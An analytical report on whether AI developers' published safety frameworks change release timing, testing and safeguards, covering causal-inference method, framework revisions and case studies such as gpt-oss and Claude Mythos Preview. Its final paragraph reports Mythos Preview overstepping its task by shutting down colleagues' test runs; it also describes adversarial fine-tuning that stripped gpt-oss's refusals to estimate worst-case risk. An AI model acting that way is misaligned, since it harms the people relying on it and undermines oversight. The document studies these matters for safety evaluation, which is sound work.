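# Comparing AI developers with and without safety frameworks to judge what evaluations change

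## What the comparison is meant to show

Some companies that build the most capable AI models have published a safety framework, which is a policy on how they test those models for severe risks and what they do with the results. Other companies release comparable models without one. Comparing the two groups' releases is a rough way to find out how frameworks affect the time between finishing a model and launching it, the tests it goes through, the protections that come with it and who can use it.

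Comparing developers is worthwhile because outsiders see very little of how a company decides to release a model. The company tests the model, publishes some scores and launches it. The scores may have determined the decision, or the company may have decided long before on commercial grounds and used the tests only to confirm its choice, which is called ratification. When the model passes, the public record looks the same in both cases. They differ in what the company would have done if the model had failed, which outsiders can't observe.

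Even careful reading of a developer's documents may not show whether a safety argument affected a deployment decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on a single document. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers never intended. The reviewers also read the company's safety framework and the test report published with the model. They still could not tell whether the argument had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research, even though they found the document unusually explicit by the standards of public justifications for deployment.

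Developers that had no published framework when they released a model (non-adopters) look like a natural comparison group for those that had one (adopters). Non-adopters use similar methods and compete in much the same market, but no framework can have shaped their releases. Some had even pledged to publish one. In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index maintained by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, still listed six companies that had made this pledge and not fulfilled it, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Non-adopters' releases seem to show the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to an adopter's release without a framework.

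### Terms

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a typical safety framework. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

A developer runs dangerous capability evaluations to test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic ran trials to measure how helpful novices found the model, and separately tested how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen.

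Evaluation gating means making a release, or its conditions, depend on the results of such tests. It is usually an if-then commitment, such as a commitment to add security, controls and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research with an advisory panel from 30 countries, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out help with biological weapons (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025). All three still released the models, so the test results changed the conditions of release but did not prevent it.

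Not every framework says when the developer would halt a deployment, though. Of the twelve that METR examined in December 2025, nine set such conditions, and those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA did not. Other commitments can be very loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 0% for evaluation frequency because the company had named no interval in time or computing power and had written only that it "typically" repeats evaluations as a model nears or completes training.

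Most of what outsiders know about a release comes from its model card (some developers call it a system card), which the developer publishes with the model to report its tests and safeguards. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, describes the company's "alert thresholds". If a model stays below one, Google assumes that the models it develops before the next regular round of testing will also stay below the matching danger level. So a developer with a safety framework can launch a model based on an earlier model's results.

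Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use of a released model, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or monitoring its users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions.

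The same launch included an access tier, a level of access open only to certain users. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic still restricts access to Mythos. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for Mythos through verification programs, and everyone else gets Fable.

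None of this applies well to open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's well-known R1 from January 2025, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and alter. In the full second edition of the safety report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out that users can remove the safeguards from such a model far more easily, and that the developer can never recall it.

### How frameworks spread

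METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which they promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. The French summit took place in February 2025. METR counted twelve published frameworks by March, including a draft from xAI, and the count was the same in December. More than half of the twelve date from 2025, so most adopters must have joined within about three months around the deadline. This suggests that the deadline affected the timing more than anything about their models did. Law has since begun to replace the pledge, as California's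 Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The frameworks also keep changing, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's alone, from 1.0 to 3.4. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found fuller frameworks at five leading developers but judged that they had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide.

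### The observed gap and what it is made of

Statisticians have a standard way to write this problem down, called potential outcomes, which they often associate with Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s. For a single release, the outcome might be the number of days between the end of training and launch. Let Y1 be that number if the developer has a framework and Y0 the number if it has none. Both are defined for the same release, but we can observe only one of them: Y1 for an adopter, Y0 for a non-adopter.

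Write F = 1 for adopters and F = 0 for non-adopters, and E[Y | F = 1] for the average of the observed outcome Y among adopters' releases. Then

$$E[Y \mid F{=}1] - E[Y \mid F{=}0] = E[Y1 - Y0 \mid F{=}1] + \big(E[Y0 \mid F{=}1] - E[Y0 \mid F{=}0]\big)$$

The left side is the gap that anyone can measure from public records. The first term on the right is the effect of frameworks on the developers that have them, which is how much longer their releases took than they would have taken without a framework. The bracketed term is selection bias, the part of the gap that would exist even if nobody had a framework.

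*Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) gives the two-line proof in much this form. The observed outcome is Y1 for adopters and Y0 for non-adopters, so the left side equals E[Y1 | F = 1] − E[Y0 | F = 0]. Adding and subtracting E[Y0 | F = 1], the average delay adopters would have had without frameworks, and regrouping gives the right side. The proof requires no assumption about why companies adopt frameworks, so the equation holds however different the two groups are. But nobody can observe E[Y0 | F = 1], which appears in both terms on the right.

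An invented example shows how much hangs on that one number. Suppose adopters wait 60 days on average and non-adopters 25, a gap of 35 days. Suppose also that adopters are cautious companies that would have waited 45 days anyway. Then frameworks added 15 days and selection bias accounts for the other 20. Other values of the missing number fit the same public record equally well:

| Adopters' average wait had they had no framework | Effect of frameworks | Selection bias | Observed gap |
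|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 15 days | 20 days | 35 days |
| 60 days | 0 days | 35 days | 35 days |
| 10 days | 50 days | −15 days | 35 days |

In the middle row, the frameworks have no effect on timing, and the whole gap comes from differences between the companies that write them and those that don't. In the bottom row, the companies that adopt frameworks are the ones under the most pressure to launch, so the raw gap understates the effect. A gap of zero would be no more conclusive, because a negative bias can cancel out a real effect.

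The same problem arises wherever people choose their own treatment. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) uses smoking as its example. If smokers would have tended to have worse health anyway, the difference in health between smokers and non-smokers is not the effect of smoking. The standard solution is to assign the treatment at random. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that this balances the potential outcomes across the two groups, which reduces the bias term to zero. Without randomisation, the bias can be arbitrarily large when the outcome has no upper limit, as is the case for a delay. No one assigns safety frameworks at random, so an analyst needs another way to deal with confounders, such as size or culture, that make a company both more likely to adopt a framework and slower to launch.

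The equation has two further limits. Its effect term covers only adopters, and a framework's effect on a company that has so far declined to write one could be larger or smaller. The notation also treats "having a framework" as a single thing, although frameworks differ between companies, such as NVIDIA and OpenAI, and over time, as with Anthropic's 2023 and 2026 policies. An analyst can compare the adopters of each kind of framework separately with the non-adopters, and the equation still holds. But with only twelve adopters, the averages soon depend on one or two companies.

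### Three questions that are easy to merge

People who ask whether safety testing makes a difference may have any of these in mind:

1. Does having a framework change how a developer releases its models?
2. Does running dangerous capability evaluations change it?
3. Did a particular result change a particular decision?

The comparison directly addresses the question about frameworks, because F records whether a developer has one. The result is an average and includes the bias term.

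The comparison gives only indirect evidence about evaluations. Frameworks include more than tests, and METR's list of common elements also covers the security of model weights, oversight by boards or third parties, and conditions for stopping work. If frameworks do add 15 days, the extra time might go on a security upgrade or on waiting for a committee to meet. Developers can also test without a framework. The companies that signed in Seoul but never published one had also promised to assess risks before deployment and to red-team their models, which means having people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. To the extent that they did so, testing affects both groups, and the difference between them largely excludes its effect. A small gap between adopters and non-adopters could therefore mean that evaluations change little, or that nearly everyone runs them.

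The comparison shows almost nothing about single decisions. Individual effects cannot be observed directly, as *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) notes, so researchers estimate averages instead. An average delay of 15 days over ten releases could mean that every release was delayed by 15 days, or equally that nine were not delayed and a bad result held one back for 150 days. Judging a single decision also requires a different counterfactual, in which the same company has the same framework and runs the same tests but gets a different score.

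Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 shows how hard it is to tell whether evaluations changed a release decision, even when the developer gives its reasons. In April 2026 the company released Claude Mythos Preview, its first model in the same class, only to a limited group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It said it hoped to open such capabilities to all users once its safeguards were strong enough. The general release followed less than three months later, according to Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). By Anthropic's account, then, it held back general release until its safeguards were ready, and this may well be true. But in the June announcement, Anthropic also priced Fable 5 at less than half as much as the Preview and said the model would become a standard part of subscription plans only when capacity allowed. A shortage of computing power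 could have kept the Preview from the general public that spring even without any evaluations.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites European Commission guidance under which companies must explain in their model reports why they went ahead with a deployment. These explanations are useful, but they are the developer's own account, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating deployment decisions before release. Comparing a launch plan dated before the tests with the decision the company made after seeing the results would provide better evidence, but companies rarely publish such plans.

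## Sorting developers into the two groups

The comparison needs a value of F for each release rather than each company, because a company may have released models both before and after adopting a framework. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, dates OpenAI's first framework to 18 December 2023, which makes OpenAI one of the earliest adopters. OpenAI had launched GPT-4 nine months earlier, so GPT-4 belongs with the non-adopters. Meta's first framework dates from 3 February 2025, so the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, counts as a non-adopter's release, and Llama 4, released in April 2025, counts as an adopter's.

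xAI has had a final safety policy since 20 August 2025 and has replaced the text twice since then, so every Grok model released after that date belongs in the group with frameworks, whatever one thinks of xAI's conduct. People who sort by reputation tend to misclassify xAI because it is the usual example of a developer without a policy. Grok 4 is harder to classify because xAI launched it in July 2025, when it had published only a draft. The draft probably shouldn't count, since xAI hadn't yet committed to it, but METR counted it, so anyone who uses METR's adoption dates will put Grok 4 with the adopters. With so few adopters, the comparison is worth running with Grok 4 in each group.

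### Who had a framework in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai (which METR lists under its older name, Zhipu) did not. The index is more reliable on which companies had a framework than on which version was in force. It assessed xAI on the August 2025 text, which xAI had replaced on 30 December 2025.

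Zhu's September 2026 collection shows no new adopters over the summer. It covers the same twelve companies that METR counted: the five above plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA.

Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, release models that belong in any such comparison, and both are non-adopters. MiniMax is one of the six companies on METR's list of unfulfilled Seoul pledges. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is on neither that list nor the list of twelve adopters, so it seems never to have made the pledge. A framework published in the last few months of 2026 could be missing from all of these lists, so the classification is provisional for very recent releases such as Mistral Large 4, which came out in October.

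Some documents resemble safety frameworks but don't qualify. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have signed a set of safety commitments from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. One commitment is to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". The Future of Life Institute prints these commitments for reference but records the three companies as having no framework. This seems right, because a shared pledge contains no thresholds of the company's own, so no particular test result could trigger action under it.

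### Three ways to code adoption

The simplest way to sort developers is by whether they have a safety framework document. Anyone can check this, and the document has a date. But this method puts a company that has promised to hold back a dangerous model in the same group as one that has promised very little.

A stricter method sorts developers by whether their framework makes release conditional on test results. The best evidence on this is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored all twelve frameworks. They took 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations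 and their reasoning.

Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, so the low scores don't just reflect an impossible standard.

The criteria closest to evaluation gating require measurable if-then commitments. Each commitment pairs a sign of danger with a required level of protection, and the company must pause development or deployment if it can't reach that level. Few frameworks come close to meeting these criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about steps as serious as a pause. It was often unclear who would make the final decision.

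The total score is a poor basis for sorting developers into the two groups because it includes points for things that have little to do with gating, such as having an executive risk officer (the median company scored 0% on that) or an internal audit function (seven of the twelve scored 0%). A company could gain many points without making any release depend on a test. Any cut-off would also be arbitrary, and a cut at the median would automatically put about half of the adopters in the comparison group. The researchers add that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that written commitments may not match practice.

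Here it works better to code each framework yes or no on whether it states a result that would stop or change a release. By METR's count, nine frameworks have such halting conditions and three do not. Careful readers still disagree about some cases. METR's nine include xAI, but the Future of Life Institute's summary of xAI concludes that no procedure connects a breached threshold to a deployment decision. xAI's newest text, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, is worded more strictly. It makes the evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use" and says the company will proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, though the company also decides what counts as acceptable. xAI's code therefore depends on the version, and for the 2025 version it also depends on the reader.

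The most demanding coding asks whether the developer followed its own document. A complaint about OpenAI shows why outsiders can rarely use it.

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog called the Midas Project then accused OpenAI of breaking the framework. The group argued that a "High" cybersecurity rating required extra safeguards against the model misbehaving, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the launch.

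OpenAI replied that the group had misread the text. It said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber capability comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model lacked that autonomy. It cited proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify the intended meaning.

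Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that a company that finds its rules unclear should clarify them before a release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

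To code this release as compliant or not, an analyst has to decide what one clause means and then whether the model had a capability that its own developer can't measure well. The release is therefore best coded as "disputed". It is also evidence about gating, because the model reached a threshold and still went on sale, and the argument afterwards was about what the threshold required.

Classifying developers by whether they comply with their frameworks would create two further problems, even with perfect information. A vague framework is hard to break, so this method favours the companies that promised least. Compliance is also partly a result of the release decision that the comparison is meant to explain. If an analyst drops every release on which an adopter ignored its framework, the remaining releases are the ones where the framework had some force, and the estimated effect rises for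 that reason alone. Drug trials have the same problem with patients who stop taking their pills. Statisticians normally keep those patients in the treatment group because they differ from the patients who continue.

For these reasons, the main comparison should group developers by whether they have a safety framework document. Repeating it with release conditions as the criterion would check whether the result holds. Compliance is better treated as a finding about individual adopters.

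### The label drifts

A company can keep its framework for years and change most of what is in it. Zhu measured how much of this change an outsider could notice. He collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers, some of them new versions and others files that a company had replaced without changing the version number. Only seven companies had at least two labelled versions, and he traced their individual commitments through twelve revisions, which gave 710 cases. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. He then checked whether the company had reported the change in its own account of the revision, such as a change log or blog post.

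| What Zhu measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Material changes the company's account did not clearly identify | 252 of 392 (64%) |
| Material changes the account did not even hint at | 118 of 392 (30%) |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 230 of 306 (75%) |
| Weakenings not clearly identified | 130 of 187 (70%) |
| Strengthenings not clearly identified | 28 of 54 (52%) |

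The 75% figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, weakenings make up a little under half of all material changes. As the frameworks got longer, companies mostly loosened the promises already in them. The disclosure gap between weakenings and strengthenings also depends on the strict standard. If a vague hint counts as disclosure, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings went unmentioned, which is no real difference. Companies seem to describe their weakenings more vaguely rather than leave them out more often.

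An obvious weakness of Zhu's method is that he was the only person who coded any cases, and the Claude models he used come from a company whose own policy is under study. A Claude model made the first pass through the 710 cases, Zhu settled the disputed ones, and later checks also used Claude models. The models' codes agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger, but agreement on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The finding about direction is therefore more reliable than the exact rate of unannounced changes, and direction matters more for the comparison.

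Meta's April 2026 revision is the clearest example of a label that stayed the same while its meaning changed. The earlier version's measure for a model at the "high" risk threshold was "Do not release". The new measure is "Deploy with mitigations", which allows Meta to launch such a model if it has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. Meta listed this change in its change log. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since Meta was already meant to reduce the risk to moderate under the old text, and a model that got there could presumably have been released. Still, Meta releases from March and May 2026 both have F = 1 under different rules.

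In an earlier change that is easier to miss, Meta replaced its framework file in March 2025 without changing the version number. The new file dropped the words "match or" from its description of covered models, so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the best existing ones. Llama 4 came out the following month, and whether it usefully counts as an adopter's release depends on whether it exceeded the best existing models or only matched them.

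Other companies loosened the numbers or the consequences in their frameworks. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x" the 2020 to 2024 rate, but it dropped both the figure and the dates. xAI had required that its models give dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Its June 2026 text replaced that limit with a general criterion of acceptable risk, and xAI published no account of this or any other revision. Anthropic withdrew its unilateral promise to pause in February 2026 and now ties delays partly to its lead over competitors. It explained that decision at length, but left out 27 of the 86 material changes in the same revision.

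Analysts can fix this by recording the version in force on the launch date along with the value of F. Zhu published the files with digital fingerprints, so two analysts can check that they are reading the same text. Scores should also be recorded with the version they rate. Six of the twelve companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have issued new versions since SaferAI's researchers published their results, so those results shouldn't be applied to releases under the newer texts.

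### Non-adopters are not untreated

In a clean experiment the comparison group gets nothing. The non-adopters here get a good deal, although not the thing under study.

Chinese developers must meet binding national rules before they launch a service. According to the Future of Life Institute, these include filing their algorithms with regulators, passing a security assessment, labelling AI-generated content, keeping records of where training data came from and making models refuse certain requests. A 2025 technical standard sets out how to do the assessment. It is officially voluntary, but regulators refer to it when they judge compliance, so companies effectively have to follow it. Regulators can fine companies up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspend a service or remove it from app stores, and few Western frameworks are backed by similar penalties.

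These rules mostly address other harms, however. The Institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly deals with frontier risks or specifies how to assess them. Shenzhen requires assessments of high-risk applications before release, but its regulation doesn't apply to DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, which are based elsewhere. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons and self-replication among the dangers of large models, but requires evaluating only whether the models can help with cyberattacks. National guidance mentions nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and loss of control, but it has no legal force.

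A security assessment takes time whatever it tests for, so it could delay Chinese releases and make the timing gap between adopters and non-adopters look too small, but it should have much less influence on whether a developer tests its models for help with biological weapons. The Institute's reviewers had the same difficulty when they graded companies' frameworks. They gave Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no frameworks, a D minus, just below xAI's D, and explained that the grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own choices.

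Mistral isn't untreated either. *Introducing Mistral Large 4* (2026) announced a preview on Mistral's own servers and a release of the weights by the end of the month. In between, security specialists, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team the model. This is real testing before an irreversible step, but Mistral announced the deadline before the testing was over, which suggests that it didn't expect the results to change the decision.

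### What changed in January 2026

Until the end of 2025, American law let AI companies choose whether to have a safety framework. Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish one. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, defined as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from one incident. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

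New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 put very similar duties on large frontier developers. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute described these two laws and California's as either in force or set to take effect. Only California's has a clear start date for releases in early 2026, so an analyst should check when the others begin before using them to explain a particular launch.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is relevant only to the few companies whose models the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act's duties for those companies began to apply in August 2025, and signing the code is one way to show compliance. Signatories keep a framework, review it at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. A company can send its framework to the regulator without publishing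 it, so a European company could have one that the public has never seen. Mistral has signed the code, so an unpublished framework is the most likely reason its "non-adopter" label would be wrong in substance.

Companies adjusted quickly. Anthropic issued a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025, and xAI reissued its own under a new title on 30 December, two days before the California law took effect. Microsoft, however, weakened a commitment. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but changed this to at least every twelve months. In its change log, it attributed the new schedule to regulatory obligations. Zhu found that companies failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions before January 2026, and 67% in the five after it. These eight revisions give no sign that the new duty to justify changes made revisions easier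 to follow, though they are too few to show that the law made anything worse.

For releases up to December 2025, F measures something close to voluntary adoption, because the American companies with frameworks had mostly chosen to write them. From January 2026, the law requires large American developers to have a framework, so F = 1 represents both the document and the threat of a fine. Companies covered by the law can't legally release a model without a framework, so the remaining non-adopters are increasingly companies that are smaller, based abroad or both. The difference between the groups then reflects jurisdiction and size as much as frameworks. Pooling 2025 and 2026 releases into one average would mix two different treatments, so an analyst should report the years separately.

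### A coding table

These codes are current as of September 2026. For an older release, analysts should compare its launch date with the date of the developer's first framework, then look up the version in force at launch. "Unverified" means no outsider has established whether the company complied, and analysts should not count it as a yes.

| Developer | Framework since | Release depends on results? | Followed? | Other rules |
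|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes, more loosely since February 2026 | Unverified | California law from 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Disputed for GPT-5.3-Codex | California law from 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Yes | Unverified | California law from 2026 |
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes, with a weaker consequence since April 2026 | Unverified | California law from 2026 |
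| xAI | August 2025 (draft in February) | Disputed for 2025, yes since June 2026 | Unverified | California law from 2026 |
| Mistral | None public | Not applicable | Not applicable | EU code |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Chinese filing and security assessment |
| MiniMax, Moonshot AI | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Chinese filing and security assessment |

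## Comparing how long models wait before release

Once an analyst has sorted the releases, timing looks like the easiest outcome to compare. The most direct measure is the number of days from when a developer finishes a model to when the public can use it. If the finish date is unknown, the analyst can count from the day the developer's own staff started using the model. As a separate measure, the analyst can record the length of any delay the developer announces and the reason it gives.

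### Which dates are public

Developers publish launch dates but almost never say when a model was completed. Completion is also hard to define, because developers save versions of a model throughout training, called snapshots or checkpoints, test some of them and carry on training. First internal use is easier to define, but companies rarely publish its date, and it can come well before the final version exists. Waits counted from first internal use may therefore include some training, so they shouldn't be averaged with waits counted from completion. The date on a model card can't replace either date, since xAI and Google have sometimes published cards after the launch.

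Many developers publish a training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end, but this is a poor substitute for the date the model was completed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a cutoff of June 2024 for two open-weight models released in August 2025, fourteen months later. It also reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of computing on H100 chips. Ten thousand such chips would finish that in about nine days, so the model could have been completed shortly before its release.

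The cutoff can mislead even more when a developer builds a new product on old data. Willison (2025) noticed that gpt-realtime, a speech model OpenAI released in late August 2025, had a cutoff of October 2023, the same as the older GPT-4o. GPT-5's cutoff is September 2024. Treating cutoffs as completion dates would lead to the conclusion that OpenAI had held gpt-realtime for 22 months before release.

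Announced delays are easier to date, but a company can only announce one if it has already named a launch date. OpenAI's chief executive often discusses upcoming models in public. A company that says nothing until launch day will never seem late, however long it held the model back. If companies with safety frameworks talk more about their plans than companies without them, they will appear to have more delays for that reason alone.

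### OpenAI's open-weight model and Kimi K2

In July 2025 an adopter, OpenAI, and a non-adopter, Moonshot AI, were both about to release open-weight models.

OpenAI first promised its open-weight model for June. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reported that Sam Altman then delayed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing". He never explained the phrase, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*, but the reason doesn't sound like a safety problem.

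On Friday 11 July, Altman announced another delay to OpenAI's open model. He wrote that the company had planned to launch it the following week but needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", and didn't know how long that would take. He explained that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Moonshot launched Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, on the same day (Samaa TV). OpenAI released its model in two sizes on 5 August. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years so it can stop* (Goldman, 2025) describes it as the company's first open model since GPT-2.

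The July delay therefore lasted 18 to 22 days, depending on which weekday OpenAI meant. Counting from June would give five to nine weeks, but OpenAI gave a reason other than safety testing for some of that time.

#### What OpenAI tested

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so tests on the version a company releases reveal little about the version an attacker would use. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore took the role of an attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

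They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in two steps. First they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Then they trained it further in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. For biology they gave it a web browser and expert data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

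The comparison model was o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. It also did worse than human experts at debugging protocols. The hacking version scored below o3 throughout, and no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model didn't reach "High" even after this training.

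OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would add to the biological capability already available from open models. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that the retrained gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than that model on average. Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the process, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. It concluded that they had already reached a similar level, so gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. OpenAI hadn't retrained these rival models for harmful use, so the comparison probably understated what an attacker could get from them.

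The launch of Kimi K2, by a developer without a safety framework, became part of OpenAI's argument for releasing. Because that launch made it easier for OpenAI to release, we can't use Kimi K2 to infer what OpenAI would have done in isolation.

#### Was the delay about safety?

SecureBio finished testing and analyzing the retrained model before Kimi K2 came out, so OpenAI must have started this work before it announced the delay. The comparison with Kimi K2 must have come later, so some of the testing, but not all of it, took place during the delay.

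OpenAI may also have used those weeks for other work. It had asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method. They made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked highly urgent. One change was a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. That test would fit Altman's phrase "additional safety tests", but OpenAI didn't say when it received the recommendations or made the changes.

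OpenAI may instead have delayed for commercial reasons or because it wanted a better model. Within hours of the announcement, a commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI delays launch of open-weight model* (2025) wondered whether Kimi K2 had caused the delay, since OpenAI couldn't risk a mediocre release. The commenter was only guessing, but journalists also linked the delay to competition. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, treated it as a sign of how hard it was for OpenAI to keep pace with Chinese open models.

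OpenAI's staff gave this reading some support. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported that Aidan Clark, who led the company's research on the model, called it "phenomenal" but said the standards for an open release were high. Samaa TV also quoted him as wanting a model the company was "proud of along every axis", which covers quality as much as safety. Wallace and colleagues tested a "near-final" checkpoint, so OpenAI hadn't quite finished changing the model when they started.

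Still, Altman announced the delay on the same day Kimi K2 launched, which left little time to study the rival model and change plans unless OpenAI knew about it in advance. The safety explanation seems at least partly true, because the tests exist and some of them took place in the relevant weeks. But nothing in the public record shows that they determined the length of the delay. Three weeks is best read as the most that testing could have added to the planned date, and it may have added much less. Since the model passed, we also can't tell from this episode what OpenAI would have done after a bad result.

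Moonshot's announced delay for Kimi K2 was zero days, but the company may have postponed the release privately, for tests or for some other reason.

### Claude Mythos Preview

For Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, the company did publish a date of first internal use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives the following timeline:

- On 24 February, staff began using an early version widely, after a 24-hour safety review during which only a small group had access.
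- On 7 April, 42 days later, Anthropic announced the model and offered it to selected partners.

On 9 June, 63 days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards. The public release came 105 days after first internal use.

The 105 days measure how long this level of capability took to reach the public, not how long a single model waited. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a new model, so the public never received Mythos Preview. Anthropic was also still working on Mythos Preview during the first 42 days. After staff began using it, the company found it taking reckless actions that the 24-hour review had missed, such as shutting down colleagues' test runs along with the one it had been told to stop, and adjusted the training several times in response.

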